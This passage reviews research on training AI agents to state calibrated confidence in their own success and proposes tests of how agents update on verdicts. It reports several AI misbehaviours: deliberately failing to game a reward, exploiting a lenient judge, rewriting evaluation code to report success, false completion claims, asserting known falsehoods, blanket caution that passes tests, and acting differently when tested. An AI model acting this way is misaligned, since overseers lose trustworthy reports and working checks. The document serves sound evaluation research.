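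The term *p*(1 − *p*) gives the agent a reason to tell tasks apart. If it succeeds 35% of the time and always says 35%, it earns 0.77 on average. If it can tell which half of its tasks have a 10% chance of success and which half have a 60% chance, and states those chances, it earns 0.84.

### Single answers first

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained language models this way on single questions, using a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model answers, analyses its uncertainty and states its confidence. It earns one point for a right answer and loses the squared error of its confidence, so its reward is *Y* − (*c* − *Y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining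 facts from several paragraphs.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

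### Scoring every step against the final outcome

An agent's early steps have no right answer to check, so Hathidara scored each step's confidence against the outcome of the whole attempt.

1. The agent makes six attempts at one task. At every step, it chooses an action and states its chance of eventually completing the task.
2. Each attempt succeeds or fails, and that outcome becomes the target for every estimate made during it. An estimate of 70% earns a Brier reward of 0.91 if the attempt succeeds and 0.51 if it fails.
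3. The step's reward *r* adds 0.2 for stating the confidence in the right format and, in some versions, a small bonus that is largest at 50%, to keep estimates away from 0% and 100%.
4. Training reinforces each step by (*Y* − *Ȳ*) + (*r* − *r̄*), where *Ȳ* and *r̄* are the averages over the six attempts. The agent therefore learns to do the task and to predict its success at the same time.

The first experiments were offline and used one recorded attempt per game by an untrained 7-billion-parameter model. The model earned reward for reproducing the recorded action and for stating a confidence that matched the recorded outcome. The table gives the AUROC of its confidence on new recordings.

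| Environment | Before training | After training | Step number and output length alone | After training, with the effect of both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores in text) | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop (a simulated shop) | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

In two environments, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output predicted success better than the trained confidence. Failed attempts run longer, so a high step number is a sign of failure. In the later live tests on ALFWorld, about 20% of attempts succeeded, but these accounted for under 6% of the steps, which implies that failed attempts were at least four times as long on average. The last column shows that training added some information beyond step number and output length. The WebShop result is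 based on only about 20 successes.

Six reward formulas gave similar AUROCs on WebShop, including the improper 1 − |*c* − *Y*|. Proper scoring can still matter, because AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, and an improper rule can preserve that order while pushing every estimate towards 0% or 100%.

Hathidara then trained the agent online, on its own attempts in ALFWorld, with four versions of the reward. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. But its average confidence also fell, from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only about 5% of steps belonged to successful attempts. Much of the improvement therefore came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Over all steps, the trained agents had Brier scores of 0.044 to 0.054, about what an agent would get by stating the average success rate at every step.

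The bonus for estimates near 50% may explain some of the remaining error, because it makes the reward improper. With Hathidara's weights, an agent with a 5% chance of success gets the most reward by stating about 18%. The two versions with this bonus ended with calibration errors of about 0.11, while the two that rewarded spread around the group's average ended at about 0.05.

### Which tasks will fail, and which attempts

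Hathidara separated two skills that an ordinary AUROC combines. The *between-task* comparison replaces each estimate with the agent's average confidence on that task, so it measures only whether the agent is more confident about tasks it tends to complete. The *within-task* comparison is between successful and failed attempts at the same task, so differences in task difficulty can't raise the score. These are the AUROCs for the first three steps in live ALFWorld.

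| Comparison | Before training | After training, four versions |
|---|---|---|
| All steps pooled | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Between tasks | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Within tasks | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |

The agent mainly got better at recognising which tasks it would fail, though this between-task gain was statistically clear for only one version. On tasks where the agent had mixed results both before and after training, the within-task figure fell by 0.03 to 0.09. None of these drops was statistically clear, and with only 7 to 13 such tasks per version, the experiment could also have missed a moderate improvement.

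The clearest change was that the agent's confidence became informative at the first step. In a check of 64 tasks, the untrained agent's single most likely estimate at that step was 50% every time. After training, first-step confidence had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70 over all attempts, but it was still no better than chance at telling successful from failed attempts at the same task. First-step confidence therefore helps an agent decide whether to accept a task or hand it over, but not whether to restart.

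The training method helps explain this. When all six attempts at a task fail, every confidence estimate made during them, including the first, is trained toward zero, so the agent learns to associate that task with failure. It can learn what distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one only from tasks with mixed results.

Live training on TextWorld improved within-task AUROC by 0.27 at the first step and 0.07 over the first three steps, but not over whole attempts. An agent trained only to use the right format did about as well over the first three steps, so the confidence reward may not have caused the improvement. With a 14-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, pooled AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.73, which could be due to chance. In live WebShop, the agent succeeded in under 2% of attempts, too few successes to judge the effect of training.

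All these results come from small models in simple text environments, and each live version on ALFWorld had only one training run. They don't establish whether the strongest agents of late 2026 could learn to notice a failing attempt during a coding task that takes hours. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) also trains on the gap between predicted and actual results, and reports better calibration and performance on a multi-turn personal-assistant task.

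### Search tools and code tools

Xuan and colleagues found that search made a small model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident in them. They attribute the difference to feedback. A search nearly always returns something, and the agent may treat having searched as evidence that its answer is right, whereas faulty code often produces an error message. However, the search questions were factual and the code questions were mathematical, so the type of question may also explain the difference.

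They then trained search agents with several rewards. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1% | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| RLCR | 22.3% | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| Xuan and colleagues' reward | 45.5% | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Their own reward gives a right answer at least one point, however low the stated confidence, and a wrong answer no more than zero. Its benefits carried over to a different set of factual questions, where calibration error was 0.19, compared with 0.61 for the agent rewarded only for correctness. The agents trained on a stored copy of Wikipedia, but they were also better calibrated than the correctness-only agents when using live web search.

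The method also reduced calibration error when the researchers trained a new agent to solve mathematics problems with code. The error fell from 0.15 to 0.06 on a standard set of problems, but only from 0.69 to 0.57 on harder competition problems. Because the agent was trained separately, these results don't show that confidence learned from search carries over to mathematics.

### Failing on purpose

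An agent that fails deliberately and states 0% confidence gets a perfect Brier reward. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier reward alone, its accuracy fell to zero because it gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence.

RLCR adds a point for success to discourage the model from failing on purpose. A calibrated model with a chance *p* of being right earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average, which is more than the zero it would earn by deliberately failing. This doesn't hold for every proper scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, which penalises confident errors without limit, deliberate failure earns more whenever *p* is below about 65%. Damani and colleagues confirmed this in a guessing game where the model could also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. The model gave the invalid answer almost every time under the logarithmic score, but under the Brier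 score it kept guessing and was right 34% of the time. On HotpotQA, though, the logarithmic score did not lead the model to fail deliberately.

RLCR's guarantee covers only calibrated models. Suppose an overconfident model has a 30% chance of being right but states 90% confidence. Its average reward is −0.27. Giving up and stating 0% would raise that to 0. Trying and stating 30% would raise it only slightly further, to 0.09, and training may find giving up first because it is easier. This could explain why RLCR halved the accuracy of Xuan and colleagues' small model, a drop they describe as reward hacking. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same questions did not fall.

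Even a calibrated agent, whose expected reward is *p*², gains little from improving at hard tasks. Raising its chance of success from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Giving the squared error less weight reduces both problems. If it counts for a third as much, the overconfident model earns +0.11 by trying, which is better than giving up. Xuan and colleagues' reward has the same effect. It is RLCR with more weight on success if its two weights are equal, but it is no longer proper if they differ.

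Another solution is to apply the confidence reward only to the part of the output that discusses and states confidence, much as OpenAI scores confessions separately from answers. When Damani and colleagues did this, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and calibration error was 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53.

Hathidara's live reward, like RLCR's, combines success with a Brier term, and the success rate on ALFWorld stayed at 19% to 20%. This is reassuring because an agent can improve its Brier score by failing predictably. But an agent that works for hours could make failure predictable in subtler ways, such as skipping the hard part of a task, and these experiments did not test for this.

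### Training on verdicts that are sometimes wrong

If a checker supplies the outcomes, training teaches the agent to predict the checker's verdict. Consider an agent with a 35% chance of success and the hypothetical checker from earlier, which passes 95% of successes and 40% of failures. The chance of a pass is 0.35 × 0.95 + 0.65 × 0.40, or about 59%, so perfect training would teach the agent to state 59% confidence.

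| True chance of success | Confidence after perfect training on the verdicts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 35% | 59% |
| 60% | 73% |
| 89% | 89% |
| 100% | 95% |

To recover the true chance from the trained confidence *q*, let *s* and *f* again be the shares of successes and failures that the checker passes. Then

true chance = (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*),

which here is (0.5925 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40) = 0.35. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the same correction, which comes from medical testing, to the pass rates that model judges report.

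The operator can't work out *s* and *f* from the verdicts alone, so someone has to audit a sample of attempts to establish which ones really succeeded. If the operator believes that *f* is 30% when it is 40%, the corrected figure is 45% instead of 35%. By Lee and colleagues' formula, even an audit of 100 successes and 100 failures would leave an uncertainty of about ±12 percentage points. Auditing more failures than successes would help in this case, because most of the uncertainty comes from *f*.

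The correction also assumes that *s* and *f* are the same for every task. If the checker passes 10% of failures on one kind of task and 70% on another, an agent with a 35% chance of succeeding on both would learn to state confidence of 40% and 79%. It would be more confident on the tasks with weaker checks, and a single correction could not fix that.

An audit of one model may not apply to another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had a model judge two smaller models' answers to biology questions. The difference *s* − *f* was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. The correction divides by this difference, so a value close to zero magnifies small errors. In one case, using the same correction for two models reversed their true order with high confidence.

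The correction can also be applied during training. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) replaced each verdict *V*, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, with (*V* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). With the invented checker, a pass would count as 1.09 and a fail as −0.73, which average to 0.35 for the agent above. The paper's largest gain with a real reward model was on school mathematics, where a small model's accuracy rose from 52.5% to 59.2%. The paper corrected rewards for right answers, but the same substitution in the Brier reward would move its peak back to a stated confidence of 35%.

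The error rates come from about 1,500 problems with known answers, and half of the answers were altered to be wrong. A checker may catch such artificial errors more easily than an agent's own plausible mistakes, which would make the estimate of *f* too low.

A checker's error rates can also change during training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of imperfect checkers and concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger may ruin it. In one study, 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:" because the judge accepted them. An agent that had learned such a trick could correctly predict a pass every time, so its confidence would be perfectly calibrated to the verdicts even though its work was worthless. In another study, a checker's false-pass rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model it checked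 became stronger. Operators therefore need to repeat the audit during training.

### New tasks and more capable agents

Trained confidence transfers only partly to new tasks. RLCR's calibration error rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 on the other datasets, which was still less than half the error of correctness-only training. Results on a single new dataset can mislead. On one set of common-sense questions, where every method was about 90% accurate, the correctness-only model looked well calibrated because its confidence was between 85% and 100% on every question.

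An agent that learned to state 35% confidence becomes underconfident if it later grows more capable and succeeds more often. Hathidara's agent may be especially prone to this, because much of what it learned was its low average success rate. Its ranking of tasks might stay accurate longer if the same tasks remain hard.

Damani and colleagues suggest that a model's confidence estimates may generalise better if it learns to make them while its accuracy is still rising, because it must keep adjusting them. None of these studies tested what happens when developers train for confidence first and capability afterwards. Further training for correctness alone could bring back overconfidence. Such training raised the calibration error of RLCR's starting model from 0.40 to 0.46 on unfamiliar datasets. Keeping the confidence reward throughout later training would let the agent's estimates follow its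 actual success rate, provided the checker's errors don't change.

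## How to test whether an agent updates well

An agent can be perfectly calibrated and still ignore every result it sees. Suppose an agent succeeds at 35% of its tasks and always states 35% confidence. If the hypothetical checker from earlier judges its work, 56% of the attempts that pass and 4% of those that fail are real successes. The agent's estimate is 21 points too low after a pass and 31 points too high after a fail. These errors cancel out over all attempts, so its calibration error is zero.

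An agent can also update correctly from a bad starting point. If its true chance is 35% but it states 70%, Bayes' rule takes it to 85% after a pass. It has given the verdict the right weight, but it was overconfident before and still is. To test updating, we need the agent's estimate before and after a piece of evidence whose strength we know.

### Feedback of known reliability

Economists have built such a test for people. In *Managing Self-Confidence*, Möbius, Niederle and colleagues (2022) gave students an IQ quiz and asked how likely they were to have scored in the top half. The students then received several signals about whether they had, each 75% likely to be right, and gave a new estimate after each one. A favourable signal has a likelihood ratio of 0.75/0.25, or 3, and an unfavourable one has a ratio of 1/3.

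The analysis uses *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, so it adds the logarithm of that ratio to the log-odds. This allows a simple regression:

new log-odds = δ × old log-odds + β × ln(likelihood ratio),

with one β for good news and another for bad. For a perfect Bayesian, δ and both βs equal 1. A β below 1 means that the person reacts too weakly.

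The students updated too little overall and gave good news much more weight than bad. Two favourable and two unfavourable signals should leave an estimate where it started, but someone with this bias ends up more confident. Both biases were much weaker in a control experiment that did not involve the participants' egos. Changes in belief also affected whether people entered a competition. The effect was about the same for more and less biased people, which suggests that people don't correct for their biases when they decide.

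Economists still dispute these findings, and later experiments have produced evidence for and against them. The asymmetry is hard to test partly because people's beliefs about their own ability start out different from their beliefs about neutral facts, and neglecting the starting belief can look like optimism.

It is also uncertain whether people react weakly to feedback. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) gave people signals with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and found that they overreacted to each signal (β above 1) while their estimates drifted back towards 50% (δ below 1). *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) found that many estimates don't move after feedback, while those that do follow it far more closely than the average suggests. An average β of 0.4 could mean that every estimate moves 40% of the right distance, or that 60% don't move and the rest move the right distance. A test should therefore report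 the share of unchanged estimates separately.

### The same measure for an agent

Applying this method to an agent's confidence in its own work is a proposal. Existing tests of how language models update mostly concern other beliefs. *BayesBench* (2026), for example, had seven open models revise their predictions as evidence accumulated, and found that larger models could overreact in a coin task.

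In the proposed test, the agent finishes an attempt and states its confidence that it succeeded. Software uses a hidden check to determine whether the attempt succeeded, then reports a pass for 95% of successes and 40% of failures. The agent knows these rates and gives a new estimate before doing anything else. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 2.375, so it should add 0.87 to the agent's log-odds, while a fail should subtract 2.48. All the agents in this table start at 35%.

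| Agent | After a pass | β for passes | After a fail | β for fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores verdicts | 35% | 0 | 35% | 0 |
| Reacts too weakly | 40% | 0.25 | 20% | 0.31 |
| Follows Bayes' rule | 56% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Believes mainly good news | 90% | 3.3 | 20% | 0.31 |

The agent that goes from 35% to 90% has moved about 3.3 times too far. In percentage points the factor would be 2.6, but it would change with the starting estimate, because the same evidence moves an estimate of 50% by more points than one of 95%. The starting estimate was also a problem for *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, which found that models reacted more to signs that a patient was getting worse than to signs of improvement. Low risk estimates have more room to rise than to fall, so the researchers divided each change by the room available, and the asymmetry remained.

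Log-odds have their own weakness, because a move from 99% to 100% is infinite. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts on coding tasks averaged 99%, so testers should ask for estimates to a tenth of a percent and report how many are exactly 0% or 100%.

A test should measure both the correlation between an agent's updates and the correct updates and the slope, because an agent that always moved 3.3 times too far would have a perfect correlation. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* reports both. For Llama 3.1 70B, the slope was near 1 in early rounds and fell below 1 later, so the test should deliver some verdicts late in a long session.

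A tester can copy an AI agent just before it sees the verdict, which is a big advantage over testing people. One copy gets a pass, another a fail, and a third an irrelevant message. The third copy shows how much the agent's estimate drifts when someone merely asks again. Random errors in the verdict are unrelated to anything the agent already knows, but a real test suite may miss the same faults as the agent. A pass is then weaker evidence than the suite's overall error rates imply.

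In ordinary work, where nobody knows the checker's error rates, a weaker test is whether the agent's changes of estimate are predictable. A rational agent can't predict the direction of its next change, because it would already have made any change it could foresee. If an agent's high estimates tend to fall and its low ones tend to rise, it has been overreacting. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* applied this principle to models that plan experiments. It inferred their beliefs both from their written reasoning and from the experiments they chose, and the two sets of inferred beliefs agreed well. However, an agent that never changes its estimate would also pass this test, because it has no predictable changes.

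### Six tests, and how caution could pass them

An agent can look well behaved by stating low confidence, stopping early and hedging regardless of the evidence (*blanket caution*). The proposed test battery has six parts, five of which need a safeguard against blanket caution. The sizes are rough estimates for one agent.

| Test | What it catches | Size | How blanket caution could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
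| Verdicts with known error rates | Weak, excessive or one-sided reactions | 80 passes and 10 fails | Lower confidence after every verdict, if the test has only fails |
| Chance results assigned at random | Lessons drawn from luck | 70 to 280 situations per group | Never switch tools, if no failure means a broken tool |
| Repeated attempts at the same task | Confidence that reflects only the task's difficulty | 30 tasks with mixed results, ten attempts each | It can't, since lowering every estimate equally leaves AUROC unchanged |
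| Tools that change midway | An outdated view of its own competence | 60 sessions per group | Lower confidence after any change, if all changes are for the worse |
| An option to stop, at a cost | Decisions that don't fit the evidence | 100 abandoned runs that the tester continues | Always stop, if most tasks are hopeless |
| Final report checked against the record | Claims of work the agent didn't do | 120 runs | Add a vague disclaimer to every report |

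The sample sizes for the known verdicts assume that an agent's estimates scatter by one unit of log-odds, about the distance from 50% to 73%, and are chosen to measure each β to within 0.25. Passes need eight times as many trials because each pass is much weaker evidence. Each trial should use a different task. Some verdicts should come from a checker that passes 60% of successes and 60% of failures. These verdicts carry no information, so an agent that changes its estimate after a pass is reacting to the word "pass".

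The tester can also report the same result to the agent through several sources. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) calculates what an agent should believe when several reports come from the same evidence. If a pass appears in the test log, then in a subagent's summary and then in a memory note, an agent that started at 35% confidence should rise to 56% after the first report and stay there. If it counts the pass three times, it will reach 88%.

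The test of luck can follow the design of Nakayashiki's experiment, which assigned results at random. The experiment used only situations in which the better tool would stay at least ten percentage points ahead even if it failed once more and the other succeeded once more, so no single result could justify a switch. It made about 124,000 requests to 11 models and cost $543. Seventy situations per group would be enough to detect an effect as large as the experiment's average, and 280 would be enough to detect a rise in bad choices from 1% to 5%. The test also needs situations in which a failure does mean the tool is broken, which the experiment did not include.

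Repeated attempts are the most demanding part of the test for strong agents, because Hathidara's within-task comparison works only on tasks with mixed results. GPT-6 Astra had mixed results on 5 of 50 computer-use tasks. At that rate, a tester would have to screen about 300 tasks to find 30 with mixed results.

To test how the agent responds to a change of tools, the tester might remove its ability to run tests after its twentieth attempt, announcing the change in only some sessions. If the change is unannounced and the agent's success rate falls from 70% to 35%, the agent needs about 14 results to tell the fall from bad luck, so it should not be faulted for reacting slowly before then. In other sessions, the tester should improve the tools or only rename one. Sixty sessions would measure average confidence to within five points if sessions typically differ by 20.

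Stopping should have real consequences, such as leaving more of a fixed budget for later tasks. The stakes should vary, so that continuing is sometimes worthwhile at a 20% chance of success and sometimes only above 80%. In Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, some models earned more mainly by accepting less work, so the results should give separate success rates for the runs the agent continued and those it abandoned. Testers could estimate the success rate of abandoned runs to within ten percentage points by continuing copies of a hundred of them.

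For the final report, 120 runs would yield about 80 incomplete reviews at the rate Smyth and colleagues observed. That is enough to distinguish an agent that misleads in 80% of them from one that misleads in 60%. A disclaimer such as "some files may need a closer look" should receive no credit. The agent should list the files it didn't open, and software should compare the list with the record. The test should also score the quality of the work, because an agent can admit gaps and still miss most of the planted defects. It is worth checking those defects as Smyth and colleagues did, by confirming that a model shown only the relevant files reports each defect and stops reporting it once it is removed.

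### What developers measure now

In system cards, where developers describe how they tested a new model, the relevant measures resemble the last of the six tests. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 5 cards include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic.

According to the Claude Fable 5 card, as quoted by the company blog Digital Applied (2026), Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its code in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, however, Fable 5 misled the user in 40 of 100 runs, all among the 53 in which it had left files unopened. The tests used different tasks, so both figures can be right, but the 4.6% can't be treated as a general rate of false reports.

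The same card covers Claude Mythos 5. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a blog post that says it draws on 886 real sessions, describes six recurring kinds of failure, including skipping checks that take almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. An agent that skips such a check never gets the evidence that should change its beliefs. Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, more often complying when a system prompt asked it to assert something it knew to be false. Someone who tests only stated confidence could mistake this fault in reporting for a fault in belief.

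When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent Codex, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The count covers misaligned behaviour in general, so false reports of success may not have halved. In Fortune (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complain that the Astra card doesn't give the number of test items in its internal hallucination benchmark. Without that number, readers can't judge whether a difference between two models could be due to chance.

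All these figures count bad behaviour, so an agent that learned from a failed test and one that hedged about everything could both score well.

### What the logs add

METR relies more on reading what agents did. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, an ICML workshop paper, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite METR's finding that agents had rewritten evaluation code to report success, and a scoring bug METR disclosed that had understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's results by 16%. They argue that a pass/fail score can misstate what an agent can do, fail to predict how it will perform in real use, and hide harmful actions on the way to a correct result.

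Their main example is the airline part of τ-bench. Using model judges and manual checks, they found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks. Nine had answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing those tasks raised the average chance that an agent succeeded five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply an average of only 1.6% on the flawed tasks. An agent that lowered its confidence after failing them would have been learning from the benchmark's errors.

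The corrected score may be somewhat too high. Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so they were more likely to find good work that was wrongly rejected than bad work that was wrongly accepted.

They also counted how often a simulated customer talked an agent into breaking the airline's policy. This happened about four times as often with GPT-4 Turbo as with Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two scored similarly on the benchmark. This is close to a test of updating, because a customer's insistence is hardly evidence that the policy allows a refund.

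Kirgis and colleagues agree that better benchmarks would help, but say designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find. They also respond to the objection that model judges will misread the logs, arguing that looking for one specific behaviour is much easier than doing the task. The work on coding reports partly supports this, since GPT-6 Astra found many more unfaithful claims when it checked each claim separately.

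Logs are necessary for testing how an agent updates because the final outcome doesn't record what the agent believed before and after a verdict. But a log contains only the verdict the agent received. If the agent's confidence rose after a pass, the log can't show whether it would also have risen after a fail. Kirgis and colleagues advise against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one. Giving copies of the agent different verdicts would provide that experiment.

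The agent may also recognize that it is being tested. OpenAI acknowledges in its GPT-6 Astra card that this evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show. An agent could weigh verdicts carefully when a prompt states their error rates, then go back to ignoring them in real use. Testers can look for this by placing some of the known verdicts inside long, ordinary tasks, and by checking whether the agent's changes of mind during real use are as unpredictable as they should be.
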